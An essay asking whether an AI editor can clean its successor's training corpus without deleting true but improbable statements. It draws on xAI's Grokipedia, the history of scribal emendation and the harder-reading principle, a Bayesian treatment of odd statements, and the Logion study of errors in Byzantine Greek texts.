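# Can a Model Safely Edit Its Successor's Training Corpus Without Erasing Surprising Truths?

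## What it means for a model to edit its successor's training text

A language model gets most of its knowledge of the world from its pretraining corpus, the large body of text it learns from before developers train it to follow instructions. Developers clean this text, and they now use AI models for part of the cleaning. An editor model selects, corrects or rewrites documents, and a later model, its successor, trains on the result. A competent and honest editor will remove a lot of nonsense, but it can also remove true statements that appear false. The successor trains only on the edited text, so it can't compare the edits with the original.

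The trouble is much older than computers, and one of the best illustrations comes from a writer who avoided it.

### A detail that Herodotus did not believe

In the fifth century BCE, the Greek historian Herodotus recorded a story about a voyage round Africa. In his account (translated by A. D. Godley, 1920), the Egyptian king Necho sent Phoenician sailors out from the Red Sea with orders to return through the Strait of Gibraltar. Each autumn they landed, sowed grain and waited for the harvest, and in the third year they reached Egypt. The sailors said that they had the sun on their right while sailing round Africa, which Herodotus calls "what some may believe, though I do not."

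A ship heading west in the Mediterranean has the midday sun to the south, on its left. South of the Tropic of Capricorn the midday sun is in the north, so a ship sailing west around the bottom of Africa has it on the right, as the sailors reported. Godley notes in a footnote that this detail, which Herodotus disbelieved, "incidentally confirms the story". Herodotus's disbelief also supports the story, because he was using the voyage to show that sea surrounds Africa and had no reason to invent a detail he found incredible.

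The voyage is probable but unproven. Spencer McDaniel, a historian who reviews the arguments in *Did the Phoenicians Circumnavigate Africa?* (2021), points out that no other independent source for it survives and that Herodotus probably got the story at third or fourth hand. The Egyptologist Alan Lloyd argued in 1977 that an educated Greek could have worked out where the sun would stand if Africa ran far enough south, so someone earlier in the chain could have made the detail up. McDaniel thinks this weakens the case, but he still leans towards a real voyage. The case would be much weaker without Herodotus's sentence about the sun. The geographer Ptolemy later declared the voyage impossible, and according to Livius, in *Herodotus on the First Circumnavigation of Africa*, people generally doubted the story until Bartolomeu Dias reached the Cape of Good Hope in 1488.

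The farming may be the opposite case. Lloyd found it absurd that sailors on an unknown coast would stop to grow wheat when they could have carried provisions, fished or raided. McDaniel suggests that someone who knew farming better than sailing heard a version that left out how the crew ate, and supplied the most likely explanation. If so, the text has contained both a plausible guess and an implausible truth for some 2,400 years, and Herodotus expressed doubt only about the truth.

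### Musk's plan to correct the corpus

Elon Musk proposed something close to the reverse policy on 20 June 2025. He announced on X that his company xAI would use its upcoming model, Grok 3.5, to "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge" by adding missing information and deleting errors (Ngo, 2025, *Elon Musk says he is using his AI tool Grok*). xAI would then retrain Grok on the result. He wrote that models trained on uncorrected data contain "far too much garbage".

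The Decoder's *Elon Musk wants to rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge" with Grok* reports that Musk asked X users for "divisive facts", meaning statements that were politically incorrect but true. He saw himself as open to surprising truths. The difficulty is that Grok, his chosen editor, had learned from the uncorrected text, and he was already complaining that it was "parroting legacy media". A model trained on that text would edit every page with the same expectations it is supposed to correct.

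Critics mostly objected that Musk might use the plan to impose his own views. He had recently called it a "major fail" when Grok answered that right-wing political violence in the United States was more frequent than left-wing violence. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher at New York University, called the plan "Straight out of 1984" in a comment quoted in Raw Story's *'Far too much garbage'*. He accused Musk of rewriting history because Grok would not share Musk's views. The Decoder noted that in February 2025 an xAI employee had changed Grok's standing instructions so that it ignored sources describing Musk or Donald Trump as spreaders of misinformation. xAI confirmed the change, called it unauthorised and reversed it.

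These objections concern the motive, and they may well be right. But an editor with no agenda would still have to decide how to handle the text about the sun.

Only part of what xAI has done since is public. *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior* noted that xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without disclosing its training data or methods. In September, Musk said that Grok would sort the contents of a page into true, partially true, false and missing, and then rewrite the page. He said this applied to books, PDFs and websites as much as to Wikipedia (Telecomlive, *Grok can rewrite Wikipedia to remove falsehoods and add missing context*). The product released to the public, on 27 October, was an encyclopedia called Grokipedia. It opened with 885,279 articles, many of which carried a notice that they adapt Wikipedia, according to *Elon Musk's 'Grokipedia' cites Wikipedia as a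 source* (Paoli, 2025).

Grokipedia offers a rare look at this kind of editing because it can still be compared with Wikipedia. Fact-checkers at PolitiFact found that many of its articles copied Wikipedia almost entirely, and that the parts that differed were prone to errors. *What did Elon change?* (2025), which compared nearly the whole site with Wikipedia, cites an earlier review by Taha Yasseri that found Grokipedia highly derivative but inclined to favour fluency and narrative over attribution. A year after the launch, Bill Adair, the journalist who created PolitiFact, checked the articles about himself. In *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, Adair (2026) reports 32 errors in Grokipedia's 5,600-word article, which carried a label saying Grok had fact-checked it, and none in Wikipedia's 700-word article. Another Grokipedia article mixed up his career with that of a baseball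 player of the same name. He also found useful context that Wikipedia lacked. His check covers only one man's biography, but he knows the subject unusually well.

No public evidence shows that xAI ever trained a Grok model on a rewritten corpus. The company went to court to block a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, as Sokhansanj (2026) explains in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*. In July 2026 it published its first such summary under the European Union's AI Act. The August update, *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), published under the company's new name, SpacexAI, lists publicly available internet data as the primary source. The company filters that data for quality, duplicates and safety, and adds text written by its own models, including Grok 4.3, partly to fill gaps where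 specialised material is scarce. The summary doesn't list a rewritten corpus, but its categories are so broad that a heading such as "internally generated data" could include one.

### Three things an editor can do to a document

According to the same summary, Grok 4.5 learned from more than 10 trillion tokens of scientific papers, legal and official documents, posts on X, source code and much else. A token is a word or a piece of one. In pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next token, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the right answer more likely. A person reading 250 words a minute, day and night, would need about 57,000 years to read 10 trillion tokens, assuming three quarters of a word per token, so nobody is going to proofread the corpus.

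An editor model can *drop* a document. Typically it scores each page and leaves out those below a threshold. If the page of Herodotus scores too low, the successor loses the whole account of the sun, the Phoenicians and King Necho. The pages that stay in are at least unchanged.

It can *change part* of a document. Here the editor keeps the page but changes "right" to "left", because ships sailing west from Greece have the sun on the left. This is worse than the omission because the successor learns a false statement under Herodotus's name, in a passage that otherwise looks sound.

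The model can also *rewrite* the document, replacing it with a new text. "Herodotus reports that Phoenician sailors went round Africa in about three years" is a fair summary with nothing false in it, but it omits the sailors' claim about the sun and Herodotus's disbelief, which was part of the evidence. A checker looking for errors in each sentence would pass it. Rewriting also allows new material in, and an editor told to add missing context is in the position of McDaniel's landsman, who wondered what the sailors ate.

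Models already make some of these choices. SpacexAI keeps illegal material out of its training data with keyword rules and classifiers, which are models that sort documents into acceptable and unacceptable. Rewriting in bulk is also practical, since Grok produced about 885,000 articles for the launch of Grokipedia. Nothing technical prevents training the next model on text like that.

### Surprising to whom?

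Here, a statement *s* is a *surprising truth* for an editor *E* if *s* is true and *P*<sub>E</sub>(*s*) is low, where *P*<sub>E</sub>(*s*) is the editor's *prior*, the probability it gives *s* before weighing the document it is editing. The threshold for "low" is a choice, and an editor that alters unlikely statements in effect sets one.

Only the second condition depends on the editor, so the same sentence can be a surprising truth for one editor and a dull one for another. The sun on the right surprised Herodotus, but not the sailors, if they existed, or Godley. It shouldn't surprise a present-day language model either, because the model has probably been trained on the passage many times, along with the explanation. The example is therefore a good illustration but a poor test. The statements at risk from a present-day editor are more obscure, such as a measurement that one laboratory reported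 once, or an event that happened after the editor's training ended.

Musk's "divisive facts" are a different category from surprising ones. A fact is divisive because of how people react to it, and a model may assign it a high probability. Collecting divisive facts protects them from an editor that avoids controversy, but it doesn't protect the laboratory's odd measurement.

### What the writer wrote, and whether the writer was right

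When people talk about correcting text, they often confuse its *faithfulness*, meaning whether it still matches what the writer wrote, with whether the writer was right.

A text can easily be faithful to its source and wrong about the world. A perfect copy of Ptolemy, for example, preserves his mistake about Africa. If an editor corrects the mistake without telling readers, they will get the right fact about Africa but think Ptolemy knew it.

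Scholars who work on manuscripts ask the first question. They try to recover what Herodotus wrote, whether or not the report about the sun is true, and they distrust wording that reads too smoothly because copyists tended to tidy. Even a correct addition can make this harder. Livius prints a translation by Aubrey de Sélincourt in which the sailors, "on a westerly course", have the sun on their right, "to northward of them". Neither phrase is in the Greek, though both are accurate and help the reader. But historians disagree about what Herodotus found incredible. According to Livius, he did not know the earth was round, while McDaniel thinks he understood the sun's path well enough and doubted only that Africa reached so far south. A reader who took "to northward of them" for Herodotus's own words would think he had spelled out the geometry, and would mistake the translator's knowledge for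 his.

A corpus editor usually needs to ask both whether a writer was right and whether the text accurately records what the writer said. People want the successor to be right about Africa and about what Ptolemy said, since "Ptolemy thought the voyage impossible" is also a fact. Musk's instruction to Grok, to find what is true, partially true, false or missing, covers only whether the writer was right. An editor could follow it perfectly and still leave a corpus with no record of anyone having been wrong.

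### What "safely" could mean

In the strictest sense, editing a corpus without erasing surprising truths means losing none of them. A model can guarantee this only if it leaves every statement alone. If it deletes statements it judges false, the guarantee depends on its judgement, and surprising truths are by definition the ones it judges badly.

A more practical meaning is that the loss is small and somebody has measured it. How small the loss looks depends on the denominator. Suppose a corpus holds a million true statements, and the editor finds a thousand of them improbable and deletes 800 of those and nothing else. It has preserved 99.92% of the truths in the corpus but destroyed 80% of the surprising ones. A developer who reports only the first figure will believe that the editing went very well.

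"Safely" could also mean that the loss can be undone. The developer keeps the original text and a record of each change, then restores the old text and retrains if someone finds an error. The editor can then be less reliable, but retraining is expensive, and by the time somebody notices an error, the successor may have edited a corpus of its own. The record also has to be accurate. Grokipedia keeps a public log of suggested edits, and by early 2026 Grok was both proposing and approving most of them, as CJR found in *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026). *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April* (DiResta and Robertson, 2026) reports that a mass rewrite of the site on 14 March appears to have broken the links between logged edits and the passages they referred to, and that the software appears to have relabelled many accepted edits as rejected. On the page about the actress Prunella Scales,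 nine of the ten edits from launch week now show as rejected, although their content seems to be in the article, so anyone using the log to reverse edits would miss them.

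## Why copyists who corrected manuscripts removed the harder reading

Copyists rarely recorded their edits. When one changed a word, the next copyist saw only the new word, and the old one survived only if someone had made another copy from an earlier manuscript. Scholars have spent centuries comparing copies to work out who changed what. They found that an honest, intelligent copyist could damage a text in ways that would not have occurred to a dull one.

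In 397 a wealthy Spaniard named Lucinius sent scribes to Bethlehem to copy the works of Jerome, who was translating the Bible into Latin. The scribes went home the following year with *Letter 71*, in which Jerome told Lucinius that he had repeatedly ordered them to check their copies against the originals. Illness and a stream of pilgrims had kept him from reading the results. He blamed any errors on the copyists, complaining that they wrote "what they take to be the meaning" instead of the words in front of them, and that they exposed their own mistakes when they tried to correct other people's. Jerome was making excuses in advance, but he described well how copyists introduce errors.

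### From the exemplar to the copy

Copyists read a few words in the exemplar, the manuscript they are copying, and remember them while they turn to their own page. They write the words down and find their place in the exemplar again. Careful copyists check the copy at the end.

Greek and Latin books mostly had no spaces between words until the end of antiquity, as Gerd Haverling explains in the *Handbook of Stemmatology* (ed. Roelli, 2020), a guide to working out how manuscripts descend from one another. To read a line, the first step in copying it, a copyist had to decide where each word ended, which is difficult without some idea of what the line means.

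In principle, a copyist could avoid this by copying one letter at a time. The American scholar Ernest Colwell thought some did. He studied the errors in three early New Testament papyri, P45, P66 and P75, and concluded that the scribe of P75 copied single letters, the scribe of P66 syllables, and the scribe of P45 whole phrases and clauses. Evangelical Textual Criticism (2009), a blog by specialists, reports that a later scholar, Junack, found this untenable. He didn't believe the scribes of P66 and P75 had ignored the meaning, and he attributed their peculiar errors to hand movements.

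The length of the stretch matters because people who hold a whole phrase in memory tend to keep its sense better than its wording. Encyclopædia Britannica's *Textual Criticism* (1911), an article by the Latinist J. P. Postgate, gives an example from a Shelley poem that describes woods of stunted "pine". Someone changed the word to "fir" before the line reached print. The line still makes sense, and only the missing rhyme reveals the change. Haverling notes that a physician copying a medical treatise for his own use was more likely to substitute a synonym than a copyist with little interest in the subject or little understanding of it.

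Copyists were also influenced by other books they had read. In one of Horace's odes, a village on holiday rests in the meadows beside the idle ox. Some manuscripts replace the village (*pagus*) with a leopard (*pardus*), apparently because a copyist remembered the passage in Isaiah where the leopard lies down with the kid. Although a leopard in an Italian meadow would have surprised Horace, a copyist who knew the Bible would have found the scene familiar.

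Copyists repeat or drop letters, and when they look back at the exemplar they may land in the wrong place. In one Latin homily, Judas comes to the chief priests and tells them to get up and follow him, they follow with swords and clubs, and he gives them a signal. A ninth-century copy in Salzburg has only "Judas came to them and gave them a signal". The copyist's eye seems to have jumped from *et dixit eis* ("and said to them") to the similar *et dedit eis* ("and gave them"). The shortened sentence still makes sense, so rereading the copy for sense would not reveal the omission, though checking it against the exemplar would.

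### Slips, trivialisation and correction

Postgate classified copying errors by how deliberate they were. Some are involuntary, such as "Mark that outcry of despair" in Shelley's *Prometheus Unbound*, where somebody misread the "H" in "Hark".

Other errors are what Postgate called semi-voluntary. The copyist doesn't intend a change but drifts towards what he expects to see. The result is usually trivialisation, in which a familiar word or statement replaces an unusual one. In most editions of Elizabeth Gaskell's novel *Cranford*, the characters eat a lunch of mutton chop and "a little of the cold loin sliced and fried". The word should be "lion". Earlier in the chapter Gaskell describes a pudding in the shape of a lion with currant eyes, and these are the leftovers. A printer who had forgotten the pudding would naturally take "lion" for a misspelling, though he may have swapped the two letters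 by accident. Postgate allows that Gaskell could have made the slip herself, because the mutton chop is mentioned so close by.

Voluntary changes are corrections, or what the copyist believes to be corrections. Postgate repeats Francis Bacon's story about a priest reading the Acts of the Apostles in Latin. Paul escapes from Damascus when his friends lower him down the wall in a basket, *per sportam*. The priest didn't know the word *sporta*, so he "mended" his book to *per portam*, and Paul left by the gate. People usually leave cities by the gate, but in the previous verse Paul's enemies were watching the gates.

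Postgate thought that copyists who changed a text most often wanted to remove a difficulty. They sometimes forged passages or cut things they disapproved of, but he considered fraud comparatively rare.

A reading could be hard because of its thought rather than any single word. The New Testament letter to the Hebrews says the law of Moses has a shadow of the good things to come, "not the image itself". The oldest surviving copy, P46, from about the year 200, reads "a shadow and the image". *Textual Problems in the Epistle to the Hebrews* (Bruce, 1992) argues that the scribe made this change on purpose. The letter's author used "image" to mean a true likeness, far better than a shadow. The scribe thought the two words meant practically the same thing, so the sentence appeared to contradict itself. Clement of Alexandria, one of the most learned Christians of the time, also treated the words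 as a pair. An educated reader could therefore have approved the change, even though it removed the author's distinction.

### Why corrections hide the damage

One character in a play by Plautus calls another *habitior*, "more portly". A copyist dropped the *h* and mistook the *t* for an *l*, producing *abilior*, which is at best a misspelling. The oldest surviving copy has this form. Later copies have *agilior*, "more nimble", a real Latin word with a very different meaning from the original. A scholar can recover *habitior* from *abilior* by undoing two small slips, but recovering it from *agilior* alone is much harder. Postgate is confident about the right word because Donatus, an ancient grammarian, happened to quote it.

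Copyists make slips without regard to meaning, so many slips spoil the spelling or grammar, and the next reader can see that something is wrong. The Salzburg Judas is an exception. A corrector works on a passage until it makes sense, so a wrong correction normally leaves readable text that raises no suspicion. Brooke Westcott and Fenton Hort, who edited the Greek New Testament in 1881, wrote that scribes' emendations "combine the appearance of improvement with the absence of its reality". They were describing how such changes look when they are made, and the apparent improvement may fool the corrector as well as later readers.

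In his lecture *The Application of Thought to Textual Criticism*, the Latinist A. E. Housman observed that accidental errors can occur in any letter of any word, while copyists make deliberate changes only where they see a difficulty, real or supposed. A copyist who corrected only one word in a thousand may therefore have corrected most of the strange ones.

Postgate valued fidelity in a scribe above intelligence. He wrote that scholars may learn more from the mechanical errors of a "stupid but faithful copyist" than from the intelligent work of a less faithful one. He thought a scribe could fix self-evident errors, since one error tends to lead to another, but should change nothing else.

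Housman rejected some critics' rule that a manuscript free of deliberate changes must be better than one that contains them, even if the first has more accidental errors. He compared this to asking whether a tall man weighs more than a fat man. He pointed out that a manuscript with 1% of its words deliberately altered and the rest correct is better than one with 99% altered by accident. He is right about those two manuscripts, but he counts every word equally, whether strange or ordinary.

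Some corrections are right. Modern critics proposed about thirty changes to one of Cicero's speeches, and a manuscript found later confirmed them. Postgate took this as the best justification of his trade, but he still thought that only a small proportion of scholars' corrections, and a far smaller proportion of scribes', were real improvements.

### Working backwards from the easier text

If copyists tend to make a text easier, a scholar with two versions can use that tendency to guess which came first. Each surviving copy is a *witness* to the wording of earlier copies, and its own wording at a particular place is its *reading*. When two witnesses differ, scholars often prefer the *harder reading*, the one a copyist would have found odder. Somebody probably changed it into the easier one, since few people would have had a reason to do the opposite. In Latin, the principle is *lectio difficilior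 potior*, "the harder reading is stronger".

The twelfth-century French rabbi Rabbeinu Tam defended a difficult text by pointing out that students who correct the Talmud don't do so to make it difficult. Erasmus, annotating the New Testament in the early 1500s, favoured the variant that looked more absurd at first glance. He reasoned that an unlearned or inattentive reader would have taken offence at the apparent absurdity and changed the text.

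According to the University of Helsinki's *Lectio difficilior, lectio potior*, Jean Le Clerc first formulated the rule clearly in 1697. He said that if other things are equal, a condition people often forget, the obscure reading is probably the true one and the clearer ones are explanations that somebody put in its place. Johann Albrecht Bengel made the rule prominent in biblical scholarship with his Greek New Testament of 1734. Johann Jakob Wettstein also made it prominent, and sometimes gets the credit for inventing it.

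All these arguments are about what a person would do to a text, so Postgate insisted that "harder" has to mean harder for the scribe. This is difficult to apply because scholars often know very little about the scribe.

In one case they can check the answer. In a later sentence of the homily about Judas, one manuscript has "the red fire (*ignis rubens*) saw me" and another has "the fiery sword (*ignea rumphea*) saw me". *Rumphea* is a rare word for a kind of sword, and a copyist who didn't recognise it could easily have changed it to *rubens*, "red", so the principle favours *rumphea*. The homily was translated from Greek, and the Greek text has *rhomphaia*, the source of the Latin word. Aidan Conti, who discusses the example in Roelli's handbook, stresses that this outside confirmation is important because the principle can fail.

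Modern editors can make the same mistake as scribes. In Dante's *Inferno*, a giant lies defiantly under a rain of fire that does not seem to "ripen" him (*maturi*). Giorgio Petrocchi's edition of the 1960s has "torture" (*marturi*) instead. Torture is what readers expect in hell, and some scholars have objected that the expected word destroys Dante's sarcasm. Alistair Campbell, editing the Old English *Battle of Brunanburh* in 1938, found a line in which the battlefield "resounded" with the blood of warriors. The line was grammatical, but he changed the verb so that the field grew dark with blood. Marina Buzzoni, who describes both cases in the handbook, thinks he ruled out the possibility that the poet was mixing the senses deliberately.

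Sometimes no copy has kept the harder reading. In the Old French *Life of Saint Alexis*, one mourner tells another that they should grieve together, "you for your lord, and I for my son". The surviving manuscripts have different words where this translation has "lord", and each version fails on metre, grammar or sense. In 1872 Adolf Tobler proposed that the poet had written *per* in the rare sense of "spouse". That would explain the variants, since several copyists would have met the same puzzling word and each replaced it with a more ordinary one. The Italian scholar Gianfranco Contini later called this pattern *diffraction*, because one difficult reading scatters into several easy ones. If the copyists had all chosen the same replacement, and it had fitted the metre, Tobler would have had no reason to suspect a lost word.

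### Counting what scribes did

Scholars choose examples like these because they illustrate the habit clearly, so they don't show how often copyists behaved this way. James Royse's *Scribal Habits in Early Greek New Testament Papyri* (2007) is the best-known attempt to measure that. Royse extended Colwell's work from three papyri to the six most extensive early ones: P45, P46, P47, P66, P72 and P75. He studied all the corrections in them and all their *singular readings*, which are readings found in only one manuscript. The scribe of that manuscript probably created them.

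Royse found that the scribes of all six papyri left out text more often than they added it. This counted against another old rule, that the shorter reading is better (*lectio brevior potior*). Scholars had based that rule on the belief that copyists pad a text, for example by copying explanatory notes from the margin into it, and Postgate still described the shorter reading as generally the truer one. Logos, a Bible-software company, reports that Royse proposed the opposite rule, that the longer reading is preferable.

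Johann Jakob Griesbach, who gave the old rule its classic form in the eighteenth century, had already made exceptions for small omissions and for the kind of eye-skip that shortened the Judas story. Dirk Jongkind argued that most of the omissions in Royse's study fall under these exceptions, and that Royse comes close to misinterpreting Griesbach. The objection appears in *Scribal Habits in Greek New Testament Manuscripts* (Wilson, 2011), which is based on 4,200 singular readings from 33 chapters. If Jongkind is right, the old rule still holds for longer passages that eye-skip can't explain.

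The papyri also show scribes making one passage agree with another. A count from a 2008 panel on Royse's work, which Evangelical Textual Criticism reproduces, covers cases where a scribe matched the wording to a distant passage of scripture:

| Papyrus | Changes that match a distant passage |
|---|---|
| P45 | 8 |
| P72 | 7 |
| P75 | 5 |
| P46 | 3 |
| P47 | 1 |

Twenty-four cases in five papyri is not many, and Colwell had found that scribes matched their text to the immediate context far more often. The panel took the cases as a sign that the scribes generally knew other New Testament texts and were probably active in the church. A scribe must have read Matthew to make Luke agree with it from memory.

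These figures show that the harder-reading principle explains only some of the changes scribes made. Early scribes also lost a good deal of text by leaving it out, and a skipped line need not be a well-meant correction. Royse's method is limited because none of the six exemplars survives, so he had to reconstruct what each scribe was looking at. He called for similar work on manuscripts whose exemplars do survive, but there are few such pairs.

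The other limit affects corrections in particular. If a scribe's change is so plausible that later copyists accept it, it will appear in several manuscripts and no longer count as singular. We therefore learn more from singular readings about the changes that died out than about the ones that spread.

### When the harder reading is wrong

Accidental errors also make a text harder. Scholars who always chose the strangest wording would fill their editions with misspellings, so the harder reading has to make sense. But clever readers can find meaning even in an error. One Melville scholar admired the phrase "soiled fish of the sea" in *White-Jacket* for its unexpected union of filth with the cleansing ocean, although the first edition has "coiled fish", meaning eels.

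Housman accepted the idea behind the principle. He wrote that scribes replace less familiar forms with more familiar ones if they see nothing to prevent them. But he disliked it when people applied rules they had learned by rote. He thought that every problem might be unique, and that a critic was more like a dog hunting for fleas than like Newton studying the planets.

Latin poets sometimes used a form of the past tense ending in *-erunt* with a short *e*, as in *steterunt*, "they stood". Scribes found it unfamiliar and often wrote *steterant*, "they had stood", which fits the metre equally well. In four places in Ovid's *Heroides*, the best manuscript has the rare ending, while the others have easier ones. The manuscripts of Propertius, which are much inferior, have forms like *steterant* in four places, and the editor Rothstein concluded that Propertius used one tense for the other. Housman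 pointed out that this supposed habit appears only with "they", which is also the only person in which the two tenses differ by a single letter. A poet would have no reason to limit the habit to "they", but a scribe who changed single letters would produce this pattern.

A different exception arises when the copyist was a better writer than the author. Educated scribes polished the plain Latin of the *Voyage of Saint Brendan*, so its more elegant and learned readings may be the later ones. Paolo Chiesa therefore prefers to ask which reading was more likely to turn into the other, whether by corruption or by improvement. This is a better question than which reading is harder, because it also allows for slips like the misprint that turned Melville's "coiled fish" into "soiled fish".

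Maurice Robinson, an American New Testament scholar, objected in 2001 to harder readings that survive in only a few copies. He favours the Byzantine text, the form found in most Greek manuscripts of the New Testament. He thinks later copyists mostly did not pass on difficult readings created by individual scribes, so a difficult reading in a handful of manuscripts is probably a local mistake. Most of his colleagues would say these readings are rare because later scribes replaced the original wording with something easier. Either process would leave a strange reading in a few old copies and an easy one everywhere else, so the number of copies alone can't show which explanation is right.

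Scholars disagree about whether copyists removed the harder reading from Hebrews 2:9. In nearly all the textual witnesses, Jesus was to taste death for everyone "by the grace of God" (*chariti theou*). A few have "apart from God" (*chōris theou*), and Origen, Ambrose and Jerome knew manuscripts with that wording. A scribe seems much more likely to have changed "apart from God" to "by the grace of God" than the reverse. Adolf von Harnack and Günther Zuntz concluded that "apart from God" was original and that somebody had changed it for doctrinal reasons.

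Bruce agreed that "apart from God" was the earlier of the two readings, but he didn't think the author wrote either. The previous verse quotes a psalm in which God puts everything under the feet of the "son of man". When Paul quotes the same psalm elsewhere, he points out that "everything" can't include God. Bruce suggests that a reader of Hebrews made the same point by writing "apart from God" in the margin. A copyist then mistook the note for missing text and put it into verse 9, where a second copyist couldn't make sense of it and changed *chōris* to *chariti*. The original would have been "that he should taste death for everyone". Bruce has no manuscript that shows the note in the margin, so this remains a conjecture. If he is right, the principle correctly identifies the older of the two readings, but an editor who relied on it alone would print a reader's note as part of the letter.

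In Hebrews 4:2 the easier reading may be the right one. Most witnesses say that the message did the Israelites in the wilderness no good, because they "were not united by faith with those who heard". This is hard to make sense of, because the Israelites were the ones who heard. Codex Sinaiticus, a fourth-century Bible, and a few other witnesses have a word one letter shorter, which makes the sentence mean that the message did not meet with faith in its hearers. Bruce thinks that the harder reading is a very early copying error, and that the easier one began as a guess that may have restored the author's words by accident.

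Another fourth-century Bible, Codex Vaticanus, has the most famous complaint about a corrector. In Hebrews 1:3, Christ is "upholding" (*pherōn*) all things by his word, but the scribe wrote *phanerōn*, "revealing", which has two extra letters. A corrector changed it to *pherōn*. A later reader restored *phanerōn* and wrote a note in the margin, which *A Blunt Correction* (2024) translates as "Unlearned and evil! Leave the old, do not change it!"

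The angry reader had just restored "revealing", so that must be the old reading he wanted people to leave alone. He was right that the manuscript had originally said this. Other manuscripts have "upholding", however, and the first scribe had probably made a slip, which the corrector he was scolding had put right. Two popular accounts have the reader defending "upholding" instead. *A Blunt Correction* takes the note as a rebuke to the original scribe for writing "revealing". *Hebrews 1:3* (2018) reverses the order of the changes, with "upholding" as the manuscript's first reading and "revealing" as the alteration.

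## Why improbability alone cannot separate a rare truth from an error

The corrector who changed "revealing" to "upholding" in Codex Vaticanus was probably right, and the priest who changed Paul's basket to a gate was wrong. Both replaced an unlikely word with a likelier one, so we can't tell which of them to trust from the word's unlikeliness alone. We also need to consider how easily someone could have written the unlikely word by mistake.

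### The odds on an odd statement

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, takes account of both. Suppose a page has an odd statement, *o*, where the editor expected the usual one, *c*. The editor's priors for the two are *P*(*o*) and *P*(*c*). Copyists get a statement wrong with probability ε, the error rate. Most of their errors would produce something else, so the chance that *c* comes out as exactly *o* is a smaller number, *e*. The probability that the odd statement is genuine, meaning that the exemplar had it too, is

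*P*(*o*)(1 − ε) / [*P*(*o*)(1 − ε) + *P*(*c*)*e*]

The numerator is the chance that the exemplar had the odd statement and the copyist kept it. The denominator is the numerator plus the chance that the exemplar had the usual statement and the copyist changed it to this odd one.

Suppose *P*(*o*) is 0.001, so that *P*(*c*) is nearly 1, and let ε be 0.01 and *e* be 0.0001. The numerator is 0.00099 and the added term is about 0.0001, which gives a probability of about 0.91. The editor should keep the statement even though it assigned the statement a probability of only 0.001, because an accident of exactly this kind is less likely.

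Another editor might see the same page and use the same formula, but with a prior a hundred times lower. It would get about 0.09, with no mistake in its arithmetic, and "correct" the text. The table adds two more cases, and every case uses an error rate of 0.01.

| Prior of the odd statement | Chance of this exact error | Probability that it is genuine |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0001 | 0.91 |
| 0.00001 | 0.0001 | 0.09 |
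| 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.17 |
| 0.00001 | 0.000001 | 0.91 |

As a rule of thumb, the editor should keep an odd statement if its prior is higher than *e*, the probability that an error would produce it. Melville's "soiled fish" is one letter away from "coiled fish", so *e* is fairly high and the phrase is suspect. Hardly anyone would write the rare *rumphea* by accident when copying *rubens*, "red", so *e* is low for that word.

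The harder-reading principle follows from this when *e* is small. Suppose two independent copies of one exemplar differ, one with the odd wording and one with the usual wording, and that copyists replace an odd word with the usual one a fifth of the time. With the other numbers from the first row of the table, the odd wording has about a 62% probability of being original, although the editor began by giving it one chance in a thousand. If *e* is ten times higher, the probability drops to 14%. The principle therefore holds only when copyists' tendency to turn odd words into usual ones, rather than the reverse, is strong enough to outweigh the priors.

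### A faithful copy of a mistaken writer

People rarely copy web pages by hand, so writers' errors matter more to a corpus editor than copyists' errors. The formula still works if ε is the chance that the writer gets a fact wrong and *e* is the chance that the writer makes exactly this odd claim when the usual one is true.

Different factors now determine *e*. It is high for a page that says water boils at 212 degrees Celsius, because confusing Celsius with Fahrenheit is a common mistake. It is also high for a page that sells a pill and says it cures diabetes. It is low for Herodotus's report of the sun's position, because he had no motive to invent it. Alan Lloyd in effect argued for a higher *e* when he suggested that someone could have worked the position out.

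Errors can enter a page both when it is written and when it is copied. Suppose the odd claim again has a prior of 0.001, a writer would make it falsely two times in a thousand, and the copying is as reliable as before. When the claim appears on a page, there is about a 32% chance that it is true and about a 97% chance that the writer wrote it. An editor that changes the wording because the claim is probably false will almost certainly misreport the writer, and about a third of the time it will also remove a truth.

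### Logion and the scholars who check it

Philologists have tried a version of this calculation on real texts. For *Logion*, Cowen-Breen, Brooks and colleagues (2023) assembled about 70 million words of premodern Greek, trained a language model on most of them, and used it to search for copying errors in the works of Michael Psellus, an eleventh-century Byzantine author. They hid each word in turn, and the model gave a probability to every word that could fill the gap.

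Genuine rare words get low probabilities, just as errors do, so Logion doesn't use a word's probability alone. It divides the probability of the word on the page by that of the most likely word within one letter of it. A very low ratio means that an unlikely word is one letter away from a much more likely one. In terms of Bayes' rule, Logion compares *P*(*o*) with *P*(*c*) and uses a very crude *e*, which treats all one-letter slips as equally likely and larger ones as impossible.

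Even this crude *e* helps a lot. The researchers planted 615 errors, one in each paragraph of about 230 words, by changing a letter to make another word Psellus used. Ranking words by the ratio put the planted error first 90.5% of the time, compared with 59.7% for improbability alone.

This method works well on random one-letter slips, but real errors are messier. In a printed edition of Psellus's history, a man who has been king twice prays for a third and fourth term and says that there is sun after clouds. Logion flagged the short word *de*. Scholars checked the manuscript and found that a modern editor had misread *hēdy*, "sweet", so the line should say that sun after clouds is sweet. *Hēdy* was only Logion's third suggestion, with a low probability, so a program that automatically inserted the top suggestion would have replaced one error with another.

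In *An Annotated Dataset of Errors in Premodern Greek* (Brooks, Haubold and colleagues, 2024), a specialist in Psellus judged 1,000 of the words that the model Logion flagged as most suspect. He spent over 100 hours consulting printed editions, manuscripts and parallel passages. He found 217 errors and 546 correct words, and couldn't decide about the other 237. Even if every undecided word is an error, more than half of the flagged words he judged were correct.

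Scribes made only 61 of the 217 errors, and modern printing and digitisation caused the rest. The scribes' errors were the hardest to detect. The best detector had a 75% chance of giving a random digitisation error a worse score than a random correct word, but only a 59% chance for a scribal error, where guessing would get 50%. Cowen-Breen and colleagues had foreseen one reason, which is that scribes tend to simplify. Their changes can therefore make a text more probable, and a search for improbable words will miss those that do.

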